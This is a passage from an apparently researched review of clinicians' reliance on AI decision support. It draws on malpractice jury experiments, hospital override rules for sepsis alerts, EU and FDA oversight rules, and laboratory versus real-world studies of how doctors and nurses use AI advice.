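Some of their accounts suggest that the same worry could also increase reliance. A senior cardiologist expected to be questioned after overruling an AI that turned out to be right. But doctors who followed wrong advice would still be responsible for the result, so they may do whatever seems easier to defend. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, since she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. She would probably defer to the hospital's approval, much as people in Tetlock's account adopt the known views of their audience.

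Nurses may also notice a problem with AI advice but be unable to raise it. An intensive care nurse described how hard it would be to tell a doctor that the AI behind an order might be wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. Even if expecting to answer for the advice made her check it more carefully, the patient would benefit only if the doctor listened.

These interviews are good evidence of what worries clinicians, but they cannot show that clinicians who express reluctance rely less on AI. Some participants had used AI or similar software, while others were imagining future use. One general practitioner had never seen AI in a clinic and could not say whether they would trust it. Abu Assab and colleagues describe the findings as perceptions, not observations of routine use. They also asked every participant about accountability, so the interviews cannot show how often clinicians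 would think about it at work.

People also have to account for themselves in an interview. A professional talking to a researcher about patient safety can easily guess that caution is the acceptable answer, but may act differently near the end of a night shift, when checking an alert means leaving another patient waiting. Haduong and Smith describe a study by Gazit and colleagues in which pressure from responsibility led managers to make poorer use of AI advice. That study has a similar problem, because it asked managers about their behaviour instead of observing it.

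Opinions and behaviour have not matched well in studies that measured both, such as Choudhury's experiment with nurses and physicians. Students in Skitka's study estimated that their aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, yet they followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions.

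## How do malpractice law and hospital rules push clinicians towards or away from AI advice?

Conventional practice may protect clinicians from blame less than many of those interviewed in Jordan expected. In experiments, mock jurors tended to judge doctors most harshly for rejecting AI advice that turned out to be right, so fear of a lawsuit could make clinicians more likely to accept AI advice. Hospital rules may influence clinicians more than the fear of a lawsuit does, because a nurse works under her employer's rules every day and may never face a jury.

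The evidence on both malpractice law and hospital rules is indirect. The jury experiments measured what people think of fictional doctors, and most of what is known about hospital rules comes from individual nurses who spoke to journalists.

### Who may be blamed for what

The nurse can follow or reject the sepsis alert, and the alert can be right or wrong. The table shows what might happen in each case.

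| | The alert is right | The alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | The patient gets early treatment and has no reason to complain. | The patient has unnecessary tests or treatment. If these do harm, the patient may blame her, the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker. |
| **She rejects it** | Treatment starts late. If the patient comes to harm, lawyers can point to a recorded warning that she closed. | The patient avoids unnecessary treatment. Nobody sues, but her manager may ask why she did not follow the protocol. |

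In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Courts therefore mostly see cases in which a clinician followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Malpractice law does not reward a nurse who correctly rejects a false alert, because there is no injury to sue over, and her employer can still discipline her.

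According to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in radiology, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images. If a radiologist there misses a tumour that the software marked, the patient's lawyers will be able to see the mark when they request the scan.

### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

Researchers from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall University tested how jurors judge a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of the 282 participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The experiment was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and Penn State describes it in *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

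If half the participants judged each version, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. According to a news report in AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

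Some of the same researchers had published a larger experiment in 2025, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows the share who answered no. Its figures come from Cheng and Shroff's summary, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), and from Brown University where the two accounts differ.

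| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality than when it had found nothing, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, this gave the radiologist no clear protection, since the results were not significantly different from those without AI. Yet Bernstein said in a 2026 interview with AJMC that wrong AI output can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. These jurors seem to have held a radiologist whom the AI might have misled just as responsible as one who had worked without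 AI.

Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. One group learned that a very reliable AI had also missed the bleed, which presumably suggested that it was hard to see. Another group learned that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive findings were false alarms. Without such figures, jurors hear about the one warning the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but not about the false ones the radiologist rightly dismissed that month.

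In the 2026 experiment, 53% of participants found a breach after two readings, close to the 56% who did so in 2025 when there was no AI. A second reading might therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although these were separate experiments and the participants may have differed.

### When the doctor follows wrong advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts compare a doctor's treatment with standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this by giving American adults one of four versions of a case. In each version, a physician consults an AI system about a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician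 accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient is always harmed, so the advice turns out to be wrong if the physician accepted it and right if the physician rejected it.

Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings meant less liability. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany, where courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of lay juries. The table gives the mean ratings.

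| Physician's decision | US public, 2020 (1,356 people) | US public, 2023 (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07. The confidence intervals show that it should be 6.07.)

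In all four groups, physicians who accepted standard advice got significantly higher ratings than those who rejected it. When the advice was non-standard, physicians got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. A physician who wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to accept standard AI advice, but does not clearly gain by rejecting non-standard advice.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller in the repeat experiment. Among Americans, the difference between accepting and rejecting it fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 points in 2023. The pattern did hold up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but an incentive less than half as large might not change many decisions. They also concluded that people judge accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as equally reasonable. Their test counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half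 a standard deviation, so a modest preference could still exist.

The German physicians' ratings are harder to interpret. Tacconelli and colleagues argue that these physicians, like the public, considered both the AI's recommendation and standard care. But the interaction that would support this was not significant in their small sample (p = 0.23). The ratings fit about as well with the simpler view that doctors should follow the hospital's AI whatever it recommends. The physicians also worked at academic hospitals and might judge differently from court-appointed experts.

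Like Bernstein's experiment, these experiments found that rejecting correct AI advice can count against a doctor. They can't show whether following wrong advice protects a doctor better than having no AI, because every version of the cancer case included AI. Bernstein's experiment did include cases without AI, and it found no clear protection from following wrong advice.

### Why mock verdicts do not measure behaviour

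None of these experiments observed a clinician using AI. Participants read a short description, while real jurors hear competing expert witnesses and discuss the case together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though the likely verdict can influence the settlement. Jurors' opinions can change what a clinician does only if she knows or guesses them, or if they affect her indirectly. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that such indirect effects could come through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

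The experiments also start with a patient who has been harmed, whereas a clinician deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that that likelihood could outweigh the jurors' preferences. Suppose 12 of every 100 sepsis alerts are right, as in the evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, and that closing a right alert always harms the patient, while following a wrong one harms one patient in 100. If a nurse closes all 100 alerts, 12 patients are harmed, compared with fewer than one if she follows them all (88 × 0.01 = 0.88). Even if jurors were equally harsh about both errors, she would be much safer legally following every alert, although 88% of them are wrong. If wrong alerts led to treatment that harmed one patient in five, following them all would harm about 18 patients, and closing them all would be safer.

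Surveys suggest that some clinicians worry about rejecting AI advice. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 American radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds, the same task as in the jury cases. About a third (32.3%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. Only two of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, so if any of the others change a report because of it, they probably have a reason other than trust.

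One radiologist commented that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". Some of the legal worries were about output that appeared after the radiologist had signed the report. She could then seem to have ignored a warning that did not exist when she read the scan. The survey did not record what the radiologists did with the software's findings, so it cannot show whether legal worries changed their reports.

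Clinicians also disagree about who would be responsible for an AI error. A European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* found that 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. In a different survey, described by Lambert, Madi and colleagues (2023) in *An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals in hospitals*, only 5.3% of 204 respondents said they would take legal responsibility for imaging results from AI. Clinicians may have to take responsibility anyway, because courts have seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the United Kingdom and Ireland.

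### When the public blames the hospital

Patients may also blame the hospital, which gives it a reason to control how its staff use AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a 2026 experiment by Choi, Kim and colleagues in which 299 participants considered harm to a patient that involved AI, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a doctor was, and were more likely to consider legal action.

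The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared ways for doctors and AI to work together. In one, the AI did the main task with limited oversight. In the sequential version, the AI produced an answer and a doctor then reviewed it. In the interactive version, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. Sequential review did not significantly reduce blame. Participants in the interactive condition blamed the hospital less and were less likely to say they would complain, though the researchers do not claim that they were less likely to sue.

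In many clinical decision support systems, the AI gives its answer first and a clinician then reviews it, as when a nurse or doctor checks a sepsis alert. If the result holds outside the experiment, a hospital cannot expect much sympathy just because a clinician looked at the AI's answer. The hospital also has a reason to emphasise the clinician's role after something goes wrong, whether or not the clinician had time for an independent assessment. The experiments don't show whether the public would distinguish an independent assessment from a quick look, because participants knew only what the researchers told them about the doctor's involvement.

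### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an alert that flagged a patient with leukaemia for sepsis. His nurse, Melissa Beebe, who works in oncology at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. She told the newspaper that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, even though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

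UC Davis described its rules differently. It said the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses who disagreed with an alert should use their clinical judgment and contact the physician. It also said nurses would not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts could be sincere, since nurses may learn a different rule from their managers than the one in the hospital's written policy, and their behaviour depends on which rule they believe applies.

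Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about a dispute over a computer alert (*AI enters the exam room*). An elderly woman had arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital with dangerously low blood pressure, and the computer flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When he examined the patient, he saw a dialysis catheter and realised that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

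A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the care team's judgement. Hart's account is one side of the story, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. A paper protocol for sepsis could have led to the same argument. But the alert gave the charge nurse a reason to insist on treatment before anyone had looked at the patient's kidneys.

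The cases show how a rule can make clinicians follow advice they don't trust. Beebe could draw blood in a few minutes and nobody would question her, but to override the alert she had to find and persuade a physician and, as she understood it, risk discipline if she was wrong. The hospital's records would show only that she accepted the advice, so managers might conclude that their nurses trusted the software and that the rule was working.

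Such a rule can still benefit patients on balance. If nurses would otherwise dismiss many correct alerts, treating sepsis sooner may justify a few unnecessary blood tests. The same argument is much weaker for giving fluids to a patient on dialysis, because the wrong treatment can do serious harm before anyone corrects it.

Nobody knows how common hospital rules that limit overriding AI are. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 31% said they were not allowed to override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 17% could override it themselves. The union has campaigned against some uses of AI, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The questions also covered staffing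 decisions, so not all of these nurses were describing alerts about a patient.

A rule can also require staff to check an alert without requiring them to accept it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that bedside staff have to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimated that about half are false alarms, and said that checking them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools and that care teams make the decisions. This kind of rule should make staff less likely to ignore correct alerts, but it leaves them less time for other patients.

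### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

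These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, it is 2 December 2027. COBALT adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older sepsis alert for years without these duties applying to it.

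Article 26 would not necessarily have helped Beebe. A nurse who needs a physician's approval to override an alert lacks authority over it, but the Act does not require every user to have that authority, and a hospital could make the physician responsible for oversight. The Act also does not specify how much time clinicians must have to check the output, although a hospital that gave them none would find it hard to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

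### Time-critical decisions under the FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. The third is that it informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and the fourth is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

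Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The FDA has now moved this point to the fourth, because a clinician may not be able to review a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach is unchanged and that "time-critical" is still undefined. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns against reading the change as an exemption for urgent decisions, because the guidance still classifies such software as a device in several examples.

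The FDA's reasoning includes automation bias, which JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* summarises as the risk that clinicians may rely too much on software recommendations, especially when time is short. The pathology experiment modestly supports this, but in the trauma experiment, clinicians under time pressure mostly ignored the AI. Hurried clinicians still have less chance to check the software, which is enough to justify closer regulation of the product even if they do not always over-rely on it.

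The device rules and the exclusion don't give the nurse more time or determine who in the hospital may close an alert. A maker could meet all the FDA's requirements and still sell its software to a hospital that disciplines nurses for overriding it.

### Does final responsibility make clinicians careful or just easier to blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also co-wrote the study of Sepsis Watch, argues that people can end up taking the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the person operating the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

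A clinician could end up taking the blame for an AI system's errors without anyone intending it. A hospital might buy a system that does not explain its alerts, while its policy leaves the final decision to the nurse. She has no way of checking the algorithm and too little time to examine every patient it flags. Beebe described the problem from the nurse's side: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." People can ask why she did not use her judgement if she follows a wrong alert, or why she ignored the warning if she rejects a correct one. Once investigators have blamed her, the hospital and the maker have less reason to fix the system.

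The opposing argument is that final responsibility keeps a clinician attentive, because she would have less reason to examine the patient if she could blame the software. The students in the flight simulation made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy. In Del Gaizo's survey, only four of the 65 radiologists said they tended to look less carefully at a scan after the AI had labelled it negative. But the radiologists were reporting on themselves, and the survey did not compare them with radiologists who were not responsible for the final report.

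The experiments on blame only partly support Elish's argument. Jurors did not judge radiologists more harshly when the AI had made the same mistake than when there was no AI, and the public blamed the hospital more when AI was involved, so in these cases AI did not shift all the blame onto the clinician. But the jury experiments measured blame for the doctor and the Cambridge experiments measured blame for the hospital, so none shows how people would divide blame between the clinician, the hospital and the AI's maker. The radiologist in the jury cases could also look at the scan, whereas Elish's argument concerns people who have little control over the result.

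Like other forms of accountability, final responsibility probably helps only when clinicians have the time to check the advice and the authority to act on what they find. For a nurse who has neither, it mostly adds a reason to comply. The jury results are consistent with this, because the clearest penalty was for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right, and a clinician can avoid that penalty by always agreeing with the AI.

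## Why can experiments misjudge how clinicians rely on AI in practice?

Most experiments on reliance show clinicians AI advice about fictional patients and measure how closely their answers follow it. On a ward, the same clinicians might never open the software, or might see its advice only after making a plan, so these experiments can overstate how much AI changes care. They can also understate it, because participants have no other patients to attend to and so have more time to check the advice.

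Studies of software in everyday use avoid these problems. They can show how often clinicians open a tool, and sometimes whether it changes what they do, but they usually can't show why.

### What an online experiment removes and adds

In an online experiment on the sepsis alert, the nurse would read a paragraph about one patient, see the alert, and choose between calling the doctor and closing it. She would have no other patients and no charge nurse, and nobody would suffer if she chose wrongly. She could not leave the alert unread. She would also probably see many wrong alerts, because researchers need enough errors to study.

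The table gives the likely effect of each difference on the reliance that an experiment measures.

| Difference from a ward | Likely effect on measured reliance | Shown or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| No other patients | Too low for wrong advice, because participants have time to check it. Too high for alerts, because participants are not yet tired of them. | In a flight simulation, people missed more of a computer's faults when they had other tasks. Both effects are inferences for clinicians. |
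| No colleagues | Could go either way. | Inferred. Groups of lay people followed AI more than individuals did, but a senior doctor might stop bad advice. |
| No consequences | Could go either way. | Inferred. A financial penalty changed how lay people used AI, but the change depended on the explanations they saw. |
| Everyone has to see the advice | Too high. | Partly shown. Clinicians often leave real tools unopened, but nobody knows what they would have done with the advice. |
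| Advice often comes before the participant's own judgement | Too high where clinicians normally decide first, especially if they are in a hurry. | Shown for lay people, inferred for clinicians. |
| More wrong advice than usual | Too many wrong decisions overall, but perhaps too small a share of the wrong advice accepted. | The first effect is arithmetic. The second is inferred. |

Choudhury's experiment illustrates the last row. Of its 21 recommendations, 11 were wrong, and participants accepted half of those, so about 26% of all their decisions followed wrong advice. If the same people accepted half the errors of a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the figure would be 2.5%. But they might check a more accurate system less often and so accept more than half of its errors.

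Some real systems, though, are less accurate than experimental ones. Only 12% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were correct, far worse than the advice in most experiments. A nurse who has dealt with such a system for months has probably learned to dismiss its alerts. An experiment with similar alerts would tend to overstate reliance, because participants who use a new system for half an hour have not learned to do this.

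*Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment on how physicians use advice about X-rays, acknowledges that a web-based study cannot fully capture the risk in a real decision. The experiment also left out the conversations in which doctors exchange information and opinions about a patient. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a 2022 interview study, many physicians who had tried a decision support system preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question that assessment. An experiment that shows the advice first makes these physicians work in an order they would not choose.

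However, experiments do not always find high reliance. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access apparently left much of its help unused, although language models may be particularly good at scoring well on written cases.

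### Physicians who kept believing a wrong label

Two recent experiments illustrate what an artificial task can establish and what its limits are. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the answers of 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. Both the disease and the drug were fictional, so the physicians had no experience with either.

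Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

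The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the researchers took 50 as the correct rating. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
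| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug much more often to patients with the favourable label, and after seeing 60 outcomes they still thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the "lowly sensitive" patients. In the second, where the drug had no effect, most physicians also came to believe that it worked.

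Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. The second group did worse only because fewer of its members got the drug. To see this, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "lowly sensitive". With so few patients, the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points either way. A physician who started out trusting the label could reasonably have kept some of that trust.

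This excuse is much weaker in the second experiment, where the drug made no difference to recovery and the right answer was far below either rating. Some physicians may have made a different mistake, reporting how often treatment was followed by recovery without asking how many patients would have recovered anyway. In both experiments, the physicians' average rating for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. People make this mistake without any AI. Vinas and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with lay people, where the labels were not explicitly attributed to an AI. Neither new experiment had a group without labels, or with labels from a human expert, so the results do not show that the physicians gave special weight to AI.

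In the first experiment, the physicians also rated how reliable the AI was, but these ratings did not predict how often they gave the drug to either group. Here too, a measure of trust was a poor guide to reliance.

The experiments show that physicians will treat patients differently because of an uninformative AI label, and that 60 contrary outcomes are often not enough to correct their beliefs. It is much less certain how far this applies on a ward. Doctors there can examine the patient and read the history, which the experiments did not allow, and this should make a wrong label easier to notice. But they seldom learn the result of each decision immediately, as the physicians in the experiments did, and sometimes never learn it, which should make a wrong label harder to notice.

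Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the AI. They think most participants probably assumed it had been validated, and that a label marked as experimental would have had less influence. Hospitals train doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so some participants may have been applying a sensible habit to an unfamiliar disease. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate this habit from bias, but they argue that the physicians should still have noticed the recovery rates, at least when they rated the drug.

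### A deadline on paper

Researchers sometimes try to make an online task more realistic by describing the conditions of a ward. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three written cases, depending on their day of birth. In one, an AI used in intensive care recommended a treatment outside the guidelines. In another, a doctor, a cancer patient and an AI decided on treatment together. In the third, an emergency team had to decide quickly while the AI disagreed with the clinicians.

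Clinicians rated the AI's trustworthiness about the same in all three cases, at 3.21 out of 5 for the emergency and 3.11 and 3.33 for the others. This doesn't show that time pressure has no effect on trust, because the clinicians were only reading about a team that had to hurry and didn't have to hurry themselves. Each case was about 240 to 320 words long, and the researchers did not record how long clinicians took to read it. By contrast, the countdown in Rosbach's pathology experiment gave participants less time to look at the image.

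Clinicians gave lower ratings for explainability in the emergency case (3.92) than in the other cases (4.47 and 4.54). But the emergency case also differed in its setting, its deadline and the disagreement with the AI, so any of these could explain the lower ratings. With 21 to 24 clinicians per case, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

The clinicians also tended to disagree with a statement that put trust in the AI ahead of understanding it. Agreement averaged 2.48 out of 5 in the emergency case, about the same as in the other two. These answers show how clinicians with time to reflect think they ought to behave. They made no clinical decisions in the study, so their answers do not show what they would do with a patient in front of them and a minute to decide.

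### The "laboratory effect" in mammography

Radiologists were testing whether experiments reflect clinical work well before the current generation of AI. For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms (breast X-rays) that they had previously read in the clinic, and compared their decisions to recall women for more tests in the two settings. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), where their performance also varied less from one radiologist to another.

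This result suggests clinicians may be more careful when a real patient depends on them. If so, experiments on AI advice might overstate how often clinicians miss its mistakes. But later work makes the effect look less general.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked ten expert readers to each reread 200 examinations they had already reported in an Australian screening programme. The readers' decisions in the test agreed fairly well with their original reports, scoring between 0.69 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.77 when another five experts read the same images twice under identical test conditions, so much of the disagreement came from ordinary variation between one reading and the next. Agreement was lowest when readers did not have the patient's earlier mammograms, which they would normally compare with the new ones.

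Readers performed somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues had found. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier studies had help in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory, such as extra images or computer-aided diagnosis. If so, missing information may have caused part of the "laboratory effect".

Soh and colleagues' choice of images could also explain some of their result. They designed each set to include ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, although five sets ended up with fewer missed cancers. Readers had therefore found only about half of these cancers the first time. Most experts normally find more than half, so we would expect them to do better on a second reading wherever it took place.

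Where an experiment takes place may not matter much. *Radiologist Self-training*, a 2022 study of 335 Australian radiologists, found no significant overall difference between those who read test mammograms at a workshop and those who read them at work. But all of them knew they were taking a test, so the study could not show how they read real patients' mammograms.

None of these studies measured reliance on AI, but they show that results from the laboratory and the clinic can differ in either direction, depending partly on what information the experimenters leave out. The same is probably true of experiments on AI advice, so no fixed correction would turn their results into estimates of how often clinicians on a ward rely on AI.

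### An accurate score that changed one plan

Few live studies exist to compare with the experiments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that evaluated a system, eight did so live or prospectively, by following new patients, and seven used only old records. Adoption depended more consistently on clinicians' involvement and on how well the system fitted into the patient record and daily work than on the algorithm's accuracy alone.

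In MARS-ED, a randomised trial at the Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, an accurate system had little effect. The system, RISKINDEX, used a patient's age, sex and laboratory results to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a trade summary, the trial covered 1,303 emergency patients, and physicians saw the score for 644 of them.

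The score had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84, which means that if we pick one patient who died and one who survived at random, the patient who died has the higher score 84% of the time. Ranking patients by chance would give an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking them perfectly would give 1. Physicians' answers to three questions about the same patients, such as how concerned they were, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.76.

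Yet the score changed the treatment plan of only one of the 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

Physicians saw the score only after they had finished their assessment and made a preliminary plan. If clinicians tend to keep their first answer, as the trauma experiment suggests, advice should influence them least when it comes this late. The trial did not test showing the score first, so it cannot show how much the timing mattered. The score differed from what physicians had expected in about half of the cases, so they did not ignore it merely because it matched their expectations.

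This was not necessarily under-reliance. The score estimated the risk of death but did not recommend a treatment, and a patient at high risk may already have been getting everything that could help. AUROC doesn't measure whether doing anything more would help, so a score's accuracy is a poor guide to how often a sensible doctor would change a plan because of it.

The trial could also have missed some of the score's influence because of how it counted changes. According to Syfrah's *NCT05497830*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, physicians reported in a questionnaire, as soon as they saw the score, whether it had changed their plan. A physician who watched a patient more closely that evening because of a high score might have answered no. Admissions and lengths of stay were similar, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a large effect, but it was too small to detect modest differences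 in most patient outcomes.

MARS-ED and the laboratory studies also measured different things. The GPs in Pálfi's experiment revised their estimates of cancer risk, moving about halfway towards an algorithm's estimate on average. The MARS-ED physicians in Maastricht could have revised their estimates of a patient's risk just as much and still kept the same plan. For example, if a doctor would admit any patient whose risk of death was above 5%, raising her estimate from 10% to 20% would not change her decision. The AI's influence on her would show up in an experiment like Pálfi's but not in a hospital study that looked for changes of plan.

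The score was also less accurate in the trial than in earlier tests. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam et al., 2024) reported AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals. Experiments can therefore misjudge how good the advice will be in practice, as well as how clinicians will respond to it.

### When clinicians can choose whether to ask

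At Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians could choose whether to see AI advice and could ignore it if they did. A button in the patient record sent the details of the visit, without the patient's identity, to a language model, which returned feedback on the diagnosis and treatment. Most of the users were clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently.

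*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of this tool at 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%). In July, use ranged from 29.3% to 53.7% across clinics. By September, it had reached 80.6% at the Kangemi clinic but only 40.7% at Umoja 2. The clinics had the same employer and software, so something about the local staff, patients or working conditions must have made a difference, but the study did not establish what.

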